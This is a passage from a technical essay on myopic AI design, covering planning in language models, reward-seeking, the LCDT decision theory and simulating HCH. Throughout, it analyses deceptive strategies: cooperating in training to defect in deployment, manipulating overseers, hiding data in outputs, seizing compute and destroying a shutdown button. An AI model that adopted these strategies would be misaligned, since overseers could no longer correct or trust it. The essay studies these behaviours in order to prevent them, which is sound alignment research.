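where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the developer sets the reward to

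R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

then Q equals M. For any myopic scoring rule, there is therefore a far-sighted scheme that assigns every action the same value. If the supervisor gives high scores to actions that lead to good results years later, an agent that plans years ahead will do well under either scheme.

A supervisor who predicts consequences can also be manipulated by her own predictions. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is persuaded by the propaganda in her prediction, and gives the paragraph a higher score. Ngo thought that if her predictions were too vague to contain the propaganda, they would probably also be too vague to train an agent for complicated work such as building a rocket.

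Shah agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic cognition, but he still saw a benefit, because a small mistake in a long-term reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small mistake in a person's immediate approval usually won't. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that learned to go in circles, and argued that a person judging each action would not have approved. MONA relies on a similar idea. Ngo replied to Shah that approval seems safe mainly when people already know what they want the agent to do, and that they would have to think about outcomes again if the agent found new strategies.

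Hubinger answered that imitation avoids the problem of manipulation. The overseer writes her own answer for the model to imitate and never judges how well the model's answer would work. She may think hard about the long-term effects of what she writes, but the model gains nothing by changing what she believes about its answer. In Ngo's example, the overseer would write the first paragraph that she thought best, and the model's planned propaganda would not affect her choice.

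Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation does not apply to imitative amplification, though he doubted that the method would be competitive. A harder question from the same discussion is which goal a model trained to imitate HCH would learn. Suppose HCH is pursuing some goal X. One model might aim to match HCH, and so work out how HCH would pursue X. Another might simply pursue X. Both give the same answers in training, so the distance measure scores them equally. Hubinger's reply about consequences shows that imitation gives the right incentive, but a developer would still need some reason to expect the first model rather than the second.

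### How myopic language models are

Language models may be less myopic than they seem. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn from existing text to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But a model can reuse the calculations it makes at one token when it predicts later ones, so training adjusts those calculations to reduce errors at later tokens as well as at the present one. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) concludes that a model will give up some accuracy on the next token if this helps it enough with the rest of the text.

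Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's early calculations might be useful later. In pre-caching, training has rewarded the model for calculating something it doesn't need yet. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too. To separate the two, they trained some models without the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier calculations. These models cannot learn to pre-cache, so any loss in performance shows how much pre-caching helped.

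The first experiment used an artificial task in which a model sometimes has to apply a complicated function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. A small model can do this easily if it calculates the function for each number as it arrives and stores the result. Normally trained models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, so they had clearly learned to prepare for later steps. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, little or no better than the 1.26 they would have got by always answering zero.

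On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger ones, including a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Janus and others saw the same pattern in informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but published no figures. Myopia reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and increasingly in larger ones. If the trend continues, enforcing this kind of myopia on a very large model would make it significantly less capable.

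Researchers have also found signs of planning inside a deployed model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or their tools had missed it.

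Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme a model produces, or its answer to a question, in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied more than ten model sizes from three families. They could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the same internal feature must cause both the planned word and the words that lead up to it. Its results suggest that models often pick a rhyme early but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

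A model can plan a rhyme without being deceptive. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model cannot make later tokens easier to predict by choosing a different one now. janus calls this property consequence-blindness and distinguishes it from optimizing only for the next token. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld gave an example with Fibonacci numbers. Suppose one part of a model has to output the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part has to output the eleventh, 89. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals for the second part to add. Pretraining would never teach this, because the second part receives the correct text instead of the first part's output. The two parts might still share internal calculations that serve both predictions.

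Consequence-blindness matters more for an HCH simulator. The simulator may have to plan a long answer before it writes the first word, which does no harm if it isn't trying to change anything outside the answer. But pretraining is consequence-blind only while the training text is independent of the model. This property weakens when developers train on text that earlier models wrote, and janus could not say what effect this would have. Developers also now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers or long tasks, so an early token can earn reward through what the model does later.

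### Incentives from outside training

A model trained with reinforcement learning might come to value reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes models that seek reward over a whole episode from "return-on-the-action seekers", which care only about the reward for a single action. The second kind would typically behave the same way and be just as useful, but might be less likely to try to take over. Their focus on a single action is close to time-limited myopia, but in models that developers might actually produce.

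How long an episode lasts is not always obvious. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* defines the "incentivized episode" as the period that training directly pressures a model to care about. If training only responds to what happens within a month, it cannot punish a model for ignoring the next century, though it does punish one that openly sacrifices reward this month for the next century's sake. A model could still develop longer-term goals, but training does not directly pressure it to.

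Since early 2026, researchers have also asked whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives, such as rewards that someone other than the developer might provide, perhaps long after training. The arithmetic is the same as for the button. If a model gives up a reward of 1 by disobeying its developer, and someone else offers it 10 to disobey, then disobeying has the higher expected reward if the chance that the offer is real is above 10%.

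Training can discourage some of this. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) points out that a myopic training process will select against models that accept bargains with their past or future versions if doing so lowers their current reward. This protection ends when training ends, and it fails during training if the bargain raises the model's reward, as it would if the model agreed to behave well until deployment.

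A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts individual actions, to teach reward-seekers to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings, if their training includes such situations. Selecting between whole models could undo this, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The commenter is more worried about models changing themselves, because long-term values seem likely to prevail once a model reasons for long enough.

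The other remaining worry was anthropic capture, in which a model decides that it is probably in a simulation and tries to please whoever is running it. Another reader noted that teaching a model to be certain about its situation would not be enough, because it could be certain that it is in a simulation. It would need to believe specifically that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged its circumstances. Reinforcement learning may do little to instil that belief, because if the imagined simulator wants the model to behave well during training, the model earns full reward whether or not it believes in the simulator.

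## LCDT, a decision theory that ignores influence on other agents

Setting γ to 0 limits how far ahead an agent looks. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger instead limit which effects of its actions an agent considers. An LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") may plan years ahead, but it chooses as if its actions could not change any other agent's decisions. Deceiving someone means changing what she decides, so an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to deceive. The restriction is broader than necessary because it also rules out honest ways of influencing people.

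### Causal diagrams and CDT

LCDT works by editing a causal diagram. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means X directly influences Y. Some nodes are agents' decisions, some are utilities that the agents try to maximise, and the rest are chance nodes, which no agent chooses.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise (X). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and finding it is worth 1 (U). The diagram is

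D → X → U.

If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

This calculation treats the choice as if someone had set it from outside. The notation do(D = right) means replacing whatever normally determines D with the fixed value "right" and leaving the rest of the diagram alone. CDT picks the action a with the highest value of

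E[U | do(A = a)].

This can differ from the utility an agent would expect on learning that it had chosen a. A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make it rain. A CDT agent ignores the evidence its action gives about things the action doesn't affect, which is why it presses the button in Xu and Hubinger's example.

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger wished for a "dumb decision theory". One idea was that the agent should plan only for the world it considers most likely. That would help if the agent thought it might be in a simulation, but not if it thought it probably was.

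Shimi and Hubinger began with classic decision theory puzzles, but dropped them because they didn't show how much ability an agent would lose by becoming myopic. They instead wrote a set of small problems, some testing ability and some testing deception.

### The rule

An LCDT agent chooses in four steps:

1. It takes a causal model of its situation in which every decision by an agent carries a label.
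2. It finds every path from its present action to another decision node and cuts the last arrow on each. Its own later decisions count as other decision nodes.
3. It gives each cut node a fixed distribution, using a prior over its own present action.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in the edited model.

LCDT removes only the last arrow in each causal path from the agent's decision to another agent's decision. If the agent writes someone a letter, it still expects the letter to arrive, but it doesn't expect the recipient's reply to depend on what the letter says.

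Shimi and Hubinger describe the rule in words, but it also has a short formula. Let D(a) be what the other decision nodes would do if the agent did a, and let U(a, d) be the utility when the agent does a and they do d. CDT maximises

E[U(a, D(a))].

An LCDT agent with prior π maximises

Σ π(a′) E[U(a, D(a′))],

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ it could take. The other agents now respond to the action the prior predicts instead of the one the agent is considering.

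The door example shows what an agent loses by ignoring its influence on other agents. Suppose an open door is worth 1 to the agent, asking reduces its utility by 0.01, and a person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 if not. A CDT agent asks, because its expected utility is 0.89 if it asks and 0.1 if it doesn't. An LCDT agent with an even prior over asking and staying silent expects the door to open with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever it does. It therefore values asking at 0.49 and silence at 0.5, and stays silent. Another prior would raise or lower both values equally, so the agent never asks.

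If a person hands out the agent's reward, every policy also looks equally good to the agent. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, noted this in a comment on the post and added that the agent may do very well if a sensor measures the reward instead. The problem concerns the agent's own objective, so developers can still use human ratings to train it.

The agent cuts causal arrows only when it makes a decision. The rest of the time, it can learn an accurate model in which its actions influence people. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought that an agent able to build such a model would also notice that the cut arrows should be there. Hubinger replied that the agent should know about them but not care, and that it wouldn't want to give up LCDT because it expects that changing itself would make no difference. On this view, LCDT limits what the agent tries to do and isn't a mistaken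 belief about the world.

### CDT and LCDT on the test problems

In the simplest problem, imitation, a human chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent earns 1 if it makes the same choice. The agent should always choose the likelier action, which earns 0.75 on average. Matching the human's probabilities would earn only (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The agent's action doesn't influence the human, so LCDT has no causal links to cut and gives the same answer as CDT.

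Iterated imitation adds a reason to fail on purpose. In the first three rounds of a four-round version, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 for each match. In the last round, a match is worth 10. If the agent got all three earlier rounds wrong, the human copies its last action, and otherwise she chooses at random. An agent that plays each round well expects 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while one that deliberately fails the first three gets 10, so a CDT agent fails them. LCDT cuts the arrows from the early rounds to the human's last choice, so each early round matters only for its own point, and an LCDT agent plays it correctly. The LCDT agent therefore earns less than the CDT agent, as Shimi and Hubinger intend.

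Two further problems concern approval. In the first, a formula compares the agent's action with the desired one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. CDT and LCDT agents both choose correctly. In the second, a human sees the action and decides the reward. A CDT agent still chooses correctly, but LCDT cuts the causal arrow from the action to the human, so an LCDT agent has no preference between the actions.

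Several problems have a version in which the agent can first rewrite itself. A CDT agent usually expects no benefit from this, because its later self would make the best choice anyway. But if the rewrite could also change its internal model of HCH, for example so that the model always gives the same easily matched answer, a CDT agent makes the change. An LCDT agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, because LCDT cuts the arrow to its later self. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent does nothing, since that takes the least effort.

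The (N,M)-deception problem is about an agent waiting until deployment to misbehave. The agent goes through up to N training steps, where an overseer sees what it does, and then up to M deployment steps. It can't tell the two kinds apart and doesn't remember earlier steps. Defecting ends the run and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment. Cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next step, if there is one. Shimi and Hubinger want it to defect every time, so that the overseer sees it defect in training.

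With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects

d + (1 − d) × 4d = 5d − 4d².

This is highest at d = 5/8, where it is about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. A CDT agent that follows this policy has no reason to change it. It reaches the training step in every run and the deployment step in 3/8 of runs, so at any given step it can assign probability 8/11 to being in training. Defecting is then worth 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 4 = 20/11, and cooperating is worth 8/11 × 5/8 × 4, which is also 20/11.

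Shimi and Hubinger give the probability of defecting as 1/3, which is the answer to the classic puzzle their problem resembles. In that puzzle, an absent-minded driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. With Shimi and Hubinger's payoffs, the best probability of defecting falls as deployment steps increasingly outnumber training steps, although they suggest it might approach 1. It is 1/2 for one training step and two deployment steps, and about 0.24 for one and ten. Their conclusion that CDT sometimes cooperates in order to defect unobserved still holds.

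LCDT removes the causal link from the agent's decision to the overseer, so the agent calculates that its choice makes no difference in training. If it assigns any nonzero probability w to being in deployment, its expected gain from defecting is 4w, so it always defects.

| Problem | Wanted behaviour | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Choose the likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| Iterated imitation | Match the human in every early round | Fails on purpose | Does so |
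| Approval by formula | Choose the approved action | Does so | Does so |
| Approval by a human | Choose the approved action | Does so | Is indifferent |
| Self-modification | Stay unchanged | Changes itself if this can alter its model of HCH | Is indifferent, so stays unchanged |
| (N,M)-deception | Always defect | Sometimes cooperates | Does so |

Shimi and Hubinger considered four variants and rejected them all. LCDT[N] cuts a path only after it has passed through N decision nodes. It fails iterated imitation and the deception problem even with N = 1. Symmetric CDT also cuts the arrows between other agents, so it would model HCH as if no copy could influence another. The last two variants assume that other agents will do whatever is worst for the agent, either regardless of its action (Nash LCDT) or after seeing it (Nash CDT). Shimi and Hubinger expected this assumption to make an agent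 too paranoid to be competitive.

### What the agent expects of itself

Shimi and Hubinger don't know how an agent should calculate its prior, but the prior makes no difference in their test problems. It can matter only if another agent, such as the agent's own later self, influences something that the agent can also influence without going through any other agent.

Suppose, for example, that starting a paperclip factory loses the agent 1 unit of utility now and gains it 10 if it finishes the factory tomorrow. The agent treats tomorrow's decision as fixed, so it can't start the factory to make itself finish. But if it already expects to finish with probability w, starting has an expected utility of 10w − 1, so it starts whenever w is above 10%. LCDT therefore allows long-term plans if the agent expects its later selves to cooperate. One commenter thought calling such an agent myopic was misleading,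 and Shimi suggested "selective myopia" and "agent myopia" as alternatives.

Byrnes saw a dilemma in what an LCDT agent should assume about its own future decisions. If it assumes that it will do nothing after its present action, it won't start any plan with several steps. It would then also be bad at thinking problems through, which takes steps such as gathering background knowledge before answering. If it assumes that it will go on deciding much as it does now, it will make long-term plans again. Shimi agreed that this was a problem for an LCDT agent meant to solve problems directly, but he thought one that only simulates another system could still think problems through.

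The prior can also bring back something close to deception. Holtman described a football-playing agent that kicks better to the left. If the goalkeeper has learned this from earlier shots, a realistic prior makes a dive to the left likely, and the agent may do best by kicking right. Holtman counted this as a form of deception and suggested a random prior, which would remove the benefit of doing something unexpected. Shimi disagreed that this was deception, because the kick shows what the agent wants instead of hiding it.

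### Other ways to ignore an effect

Similar rules predate LCDT. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, developed an idea of Chris Olah's that doesn't need a separate prior. The agent ignores its influence on a variable by treating that variable's distribution as fixed at the one its own policy produces. A policy is acceptable if no other policy would do better with that distribution held fixed.

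Her example is an AI with a shutdown button and four possible actions:

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes, by the AI | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by a human | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is acceptable. If the AI always makes 10 paperclips, for example, someone presses the button, and shutting down would then have scored 10 instead of 0. The solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips half the time. Someone then presses the button half the time, so both actions are worth 5, while destroying the button is worth only 4.5.

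LCDT behaves very differently from Taylor's AI, which ignores its effect on the button itself, because LCDT ignores only its effect on the human's decision to press it. Let b be the fixed probability that the human tries to press the button. Shutting down is worth 10b and making 10 paperclips is worth 10(1 − b). Destroying the button is a physical act that works whatever the human decides, so it is worth 9. An LCDT agent would therefore destroy the button whenever b is between 0.1 and 0.9.

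*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes making the ignored variable artificially independent of the action, which is simpler than Taylor's rule. This approach needs an implicit distribution for that variable, much as LCDT needs a prior.

Holtman classed LCDT as a counterfactual planner. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how to define an imaginary world by editing a model of the real one, for example by putting a six on every side of a die. A counterfactual planner finds the best action in the imaginary world and carries it out in the real one. In the imaginary world, Holtman's own designs mainly change the software running inside the agent and leave the physical world alone. He thought this more coherent than LCDT's planning world, where people fail to react to what is in front of them.

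The closest relative is a method from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political views are an example. If Z(ā) is the state that the delicate part would be in after some default action ā, the agent maximises

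E[U(a, Z(ā))].

This is the LCDT formula with the delicate state in place of other agents' decisions and a prior that assigns probability 1 to the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z(ā): simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state changes by itself, or hold the state at its present value. LCDT's missing prior could be chosen in similar ways.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way is worth 1. Taking the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. An agent that treats his position as fixed takes the long way, but if he falls in by accident, it notices and takes the short way.

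LCDT doesn't cut the agent's influence on his position in the river, because his position isn't a decision. If the agent expects to take the short way as its next action with a probability above 10%, pushing him in is worth more than taking the long way, so LCDT wouldn't protect him.

Farquhar and colleagues also explain what cuts achieve in terms of instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive over something if it would influence that thing in order to get higher utility. In a diagram with one decision, this is possible only if a path runs from the action through that thing to the utility. LCDT's cuts remove every such path through another agent's decision.

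But an agent with no reason to change something may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, and LCDT relies on the assumption that side effects on people's decisions are unlikely to do harm.

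### A burnt kite and two rewired buttons

In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman argued that LCDT agents would have to plan with contradictory beliefs about the world. He imagined an agent that can either remark on the weather or burn a man's kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10% chance that it burns the kite. When the agent considers burning the kite, it still has to believe there is a 90% chance that the man can fly it. The agent is then almost certain that the kite no longer exists and fairly confident that the man is flying it.

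Nearly everything an agent does changes other people's options at least slightly. Collman concluded that an LCDT agent must either believe that its actions do nothing or accept such contradictions. Hubinger accepted the contradictions. He said they arise only when the agent makes a decision, so they don't affect what it learns, and a simulator of HCH doesn't need to change anyone's options.

Holtman pointed out that a contradictory model still produces a number for every action. In the agent's model, the man would go through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. Strange predictions can lead to bad choices, but Holtman thought a model could be wrong in ways that remove a dangerous incentive and leave the agent good at its job.

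Collman later suggested that the modeller add a node for other people's future options directly after the agent's action, and treat that node as an agent too. This removes the contradiction, but the agent then expects most of its actions to fail. For instance, it would predict that the kite won't burn.

In his second example, which doesn't depend on a contradiction, a person is about to press one of two buttons, A or B, and the agent can swap their wires. Suppose the agent gets 1 from the effect originally wired to A and 0 from the effect originally wired to B, and the person will press B with probability 0.9. The agent expects 0.1 if it leaves the wires alone and 0.9 if it swaps them. Swapping them doesn't change which button she presses, so LCDT doesn't rule it out, even though the button no longer does what she intended.

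Shimi answered that this isn't deception, because the agent would have no reason to hide the swap and an overseer could notice it in training. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide it, but said it wouldn't try to reveal it either. If the developers train away every trick they notice, the agent may be left with the ones they missed. LCDT removes deliberate concealment, but some tricks are hard to see anyway, which is a serious gap in the claim that LCDT exposes bad behaviour during training.

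Collman also worried that an LCDT agent would do harm. It gives no weight to effects that come about through other agents' decisions, so it would accept an arbitrarily bad effect of that kind for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same regardless. Holtman had seen the same indifference as an advantage for bystanders, because an agent that can't predict how people will react to it has little reason to manipulate them into helping.

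Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and that making it behave well is a separate task. He argued that if the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where developers can see and correct it. Collman accepted that LCDT would probably prevent deception in this sense, but he doubted that developers could find a goal for which such an agent behaves acceptably in training. He thought it would do unacceptable things with almost any goal if side effects on people were possible. Hubinger proposed giving it no goal except imitating HCH.

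### Deciding which nodes are agents

LCDT's guarantees hold only if the agent's model labels decisions correctly, as Shimi and Hubinger admit. If the agent models a person as a collection of small parts, none of which is an agent, LCDT has no causal links to cut. One commenter imagined such an agent reasoning that it could never influence another agent, but that it had found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that make useful things happen.

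Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a learned model might contain the concept of an agent by default, since language models have to reproduce a lot of text about agents. They also suggested training the system to label agents as humans do, because people tend to see agents where there are none, which is the safer kind of mistake. Holtman thought even imperfect labels would prevent some manipulation.

Kenton and colleagues offer a test for agency that doesn't depend on human judgement. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

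To apply the test to the mouse, an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse starts going left. The experimenter then arranges things so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location, it had been responding for the sake of what its choice achieved, so the choice is a decision. Repeating such tests for every variable gives a labelled diagram. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that agents always respond to changes by maximising their expected utility.

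People pass the test easily because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. Trained AI systems often fail it. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies learned by reinforcement learning stop adapting once training ends, so they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. If an LCDT agent's labels came from this test, LCDT might therefore not stop it from manipulating another AI system, or from planning through its own later decisions if its policy were frozen. To prevent this, the diagram would have to include the process that created each system.

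The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram leaves out a decision, the test labels that decision's direct effects as decisions, which is a fairly safe mistake. But Kenton and colleagues say the level of detail may affect whether the test finds agents at all. The test therefore doesn't settle what happens when a system models a person as many small parts.

In two known cases, the test gives wrong labels even with a suitable choice of variables. It treats a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent, which wouldn't matter for LCDT because LCDT also cuts the arrows to its own later decisions. More seriously, the test can miss an agent whose choice affects only someone else's payoff, and LCDT would then not cut the arrows to that agent.

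Leaving out an agent label can make a dangerous system look safe. In a common type of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of the reward for each one. If the modeller labels only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the world, because the critic appears to be optimized only for accurate predictions. But the critic and actor together do influence the world to get reward.

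Labelling the agents in the diagram correctly may not be enough. An earlier proposal for safer recommender systems was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. The diagram has no path from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the reward. But if developers built the model from past users' clicks, it already reflects how recommendations change people. If people reacted differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is therefore trying to influence its users. They conclude that modellers can trust this kind of analysis only if nothing in the diagram except the decisions adapts in this way. An LCDT agent that learned its model from data about people could have the same hidden dependence, and LCDT could not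 remove it because the diagram would have no arrow to cut.

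## The argument that a myopic simulator of HCH would stay capable

An agent that ignores its influence on people is bad at most jobs. Shimi and Hubinger think this would not make it worse at simulating HCH, because it only has to work out what HCH would say and write that down. If they are right, the agent could be about as capable as HCH and have no reason of its own to deceive anyone.

### Argmax HCH

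Shimi and Hubinger call this task Argmax HCH in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. It is the imitation problem with HCH in place of the human, so the agent earns 1 for matching HCH's answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is where a city should build a flood barrier, and the agent's model of HCH gives the north bank a probability of 0.5, the south bank 0.3 and no barrier 0.2. CDT and LCDT agents both answer "north bank", which has the highest expected utility, 0.5.

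In the second version, the agent can first rewrite itself, including any of its simulated copies of H. Nobody can run the real HCH, so the agent compares its answer with its own model of HCH. A CDT agent would make the simulated H at the top of the tree always answer "north bank", because this raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The agent would then no longer be useful, because the city would get "north bank" as the reply to every later question, even one about hospital beds.

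An LCDT agent treats the simulated copies of H as other agents, so it is indifferent to the rewrite and leaves the model unchanged. In this case, the agent's myopia preserves its capability.

Scoring only exact matches would work poorly for longer answers. Suppose HCH has a 10% chance of replying "I can't tell" and a 90% chance of recommending the north bank in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of only 0.09%, so the agent answers "I can't tell", the most likely single reply. To avoid this, a developer would need a measure of distance that counts two wordings of the same advice as close.

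Hubinger also used Argmax HCH to answer Collman's worry that an LCDT agent would accept terrible side effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere. He argued that a simulator of HCH has no gain to make elsewhere, because the only utility it can affect without going through another agent is the match between its next action and HCH's. It won't delete itself to free up disk space, because HCH wouldn't. Hubinger claimed that an LCDT agent with a reasonably accurate model of HCH would be aligned, and said he knew of no other decision theory for which this was true. He also thought such an agent could safely use its intelligence to make the simulation efficient, for example by choosing methods and dividing computing time among them. Collman's strongest objection concerns this last claim.

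### The simulator's aim and HCH's aims

To predict what HCH would say about the flood barrier, the simulator has to think about rainfall and city budgets decades from now. Shimi explained that it does this only to work out what HCH would do next. Suppose the simulator discovers that a barrier on the south bank would save more lives, but that HCH would miss this and recommend the north bank. The simulator would still answer "north bank", because it is trying to predict HCH's answer and doesn't share HCH's aim of finding the best site.

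In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger, posting as evhub, stressed that the simulator need not work like HCH internally. It could use any powerful method of reasoning and planning, as long as it uses that method to produce the action closest to HCH's. He thought such an agent could do jobs that need long-range planning, such as running a company.

Shimi expected simulation to be more powerful than ordinary imitation learning, in which a system copies behaviour it has seen. Nobody has seen a full HCH tree at work, but a simulator could in principle model one from a description alone, much as an engineer can predict how an unbuilt bridge would behave.

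Yudkowsky asked what would stop the simulator from seizing more computing power, which would help it match HCH. Hubinger answered that the simulator's objective concerns only its own actions. He cited the alignment researcher Alex Turner's work on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same resources. Turner proved that this tendency disappears when goals concern an agent's history of actions and observations instead of the state of the world.

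That is a result about goals in general, and one particular goal could still favour seizing computers. If a simulator of HCH gives a single answer, any computing power the answer brings will arrive too late to improve that answer. If it works in several steps, extra power gained at an early step could help at a later one. LCDT removes this incentive by cutting the arrow from the agent's current decision to its later ones. Hubinger agreed that an objective about actions is not quite enough by itself.

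### What training would reveal

Hubinger described the purpose of LCDT as making an agent defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training. An LCDT agent that wants to do something harmful has no reason to wait until deployment, because it ignores its influence on the overseers and on its own later self. Developers could then adjust the agent until it behaved well in training, without worrying that it was only pretending.

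The intuition behind this, as the AI researcher Leo Gao explained when commenting on Hubinger's plan, is that a model trying to hide a bad aim may succeed, but one that isn't trying to hide it would have to get very lucky for its overseers not to notice.

This argument rules out only one cause of a difference between training and deployment. If training included many questions about flood barriers and none about vaccines, the simulator's model of H might be accurate on the first subject and badly wrong on the second, and nothing in training would show this. The "if and only if" holds for deliberate concealment by the simulator, but only loosely for bad behaviour in general.

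It also fails if HCH itself deceives. If H would answer honestly while people are testing her and mislead them afterwards, a perfect simulator would do the same.

Shimi and Hubinger still expected some benefit in this case. They thought an agent built to simulate a specified system would have to model that system explicitly, which should make it easier to understand than a network that training had merely shaped to act like HCH. A myopic agent that can simulate many different systems, as some researchers think language models do, also has no reason to make its users more predictable. Developers could compare several of its simulations for signs of deception, whereas a deceptive agent posing as a simulator would interfere with the tests. Shimi added that even a simulator of a deceptive agent has no reason to hide how the simulation works. He called this a very small comfort, and he was less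 convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be honest.

Collman doubted that the workings would be any clearer. The agent's causal model might have only three parts:

data → Argmax HCH function → action.

The middle part would do all the difficult work, and it could be as opaque as any neural network. The agent has to run this function but doesn't have to understand it. LCDT would then be a thin wrapper around the system that developers were originally worried about.

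Shimi replied that a competitive agent would need to model a human in much more detail than a single box, and that developers would at least know which part of the diagram represented the human and could see from the arrows what causes what. Collman answered that much of the knowledge needed to model H might be knowledge of people in general, which could be spread throughout the system. A diagram with enough detail to predict a person might also be no easier to read than a network. He said he was partly playing devil's advocate and shared Shimi's intuition, but could find no principled reason for it. LCDT doesn't require a readable model, so the benefit would have to come from how developers build the model.

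### Far-reaching results and far-reaching reasoning

The first step of Hubinger's 2021 plan is to describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never deceive. His best guess was myopic agents. Yudkowsky thought this first step contained the whole difficulty. He compared it to mice putting a bell on the cat, and the other steps to the neat things the mice could do afterwards.

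Yudkowsky asked what such a system would do that was powerful enough to matter. Researchers in this debate often discuss a "pivotal act", a single act drastic enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's example was designing a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine, that has planned effects over hours and days. He argued that it makes no difference whether something like a myopic HCH does the designing, because the far-sightedness lies in the work the whole system does. Transistors contain no model of the future either, but a computer made of them can still plan.

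Another participant, TekhneMakre, read this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans reliably bring about distant results that it chose in advance, the AI must have reasoned about distant results. Either the supposedly myopic parts were not myopic, or together they form a reasoner that is not myopic. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading, and Turner later gave a reason to believe it. Someone who always reaches the shop, even when one of the two roads there is closed, must act differently depending on which one it is. A pivotal act could go wrong in far more ways, including people trying to shut the AI down, and a reliable plan has to deal with all of them.

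Hubinger agreed that the AI would have to reason about far-reaching consequences, but said this had nothing to do with myopia as he used the word. Wentworth tried to find the actual disagreement by dividing what he took to be Yudkowsky's view into two claims:

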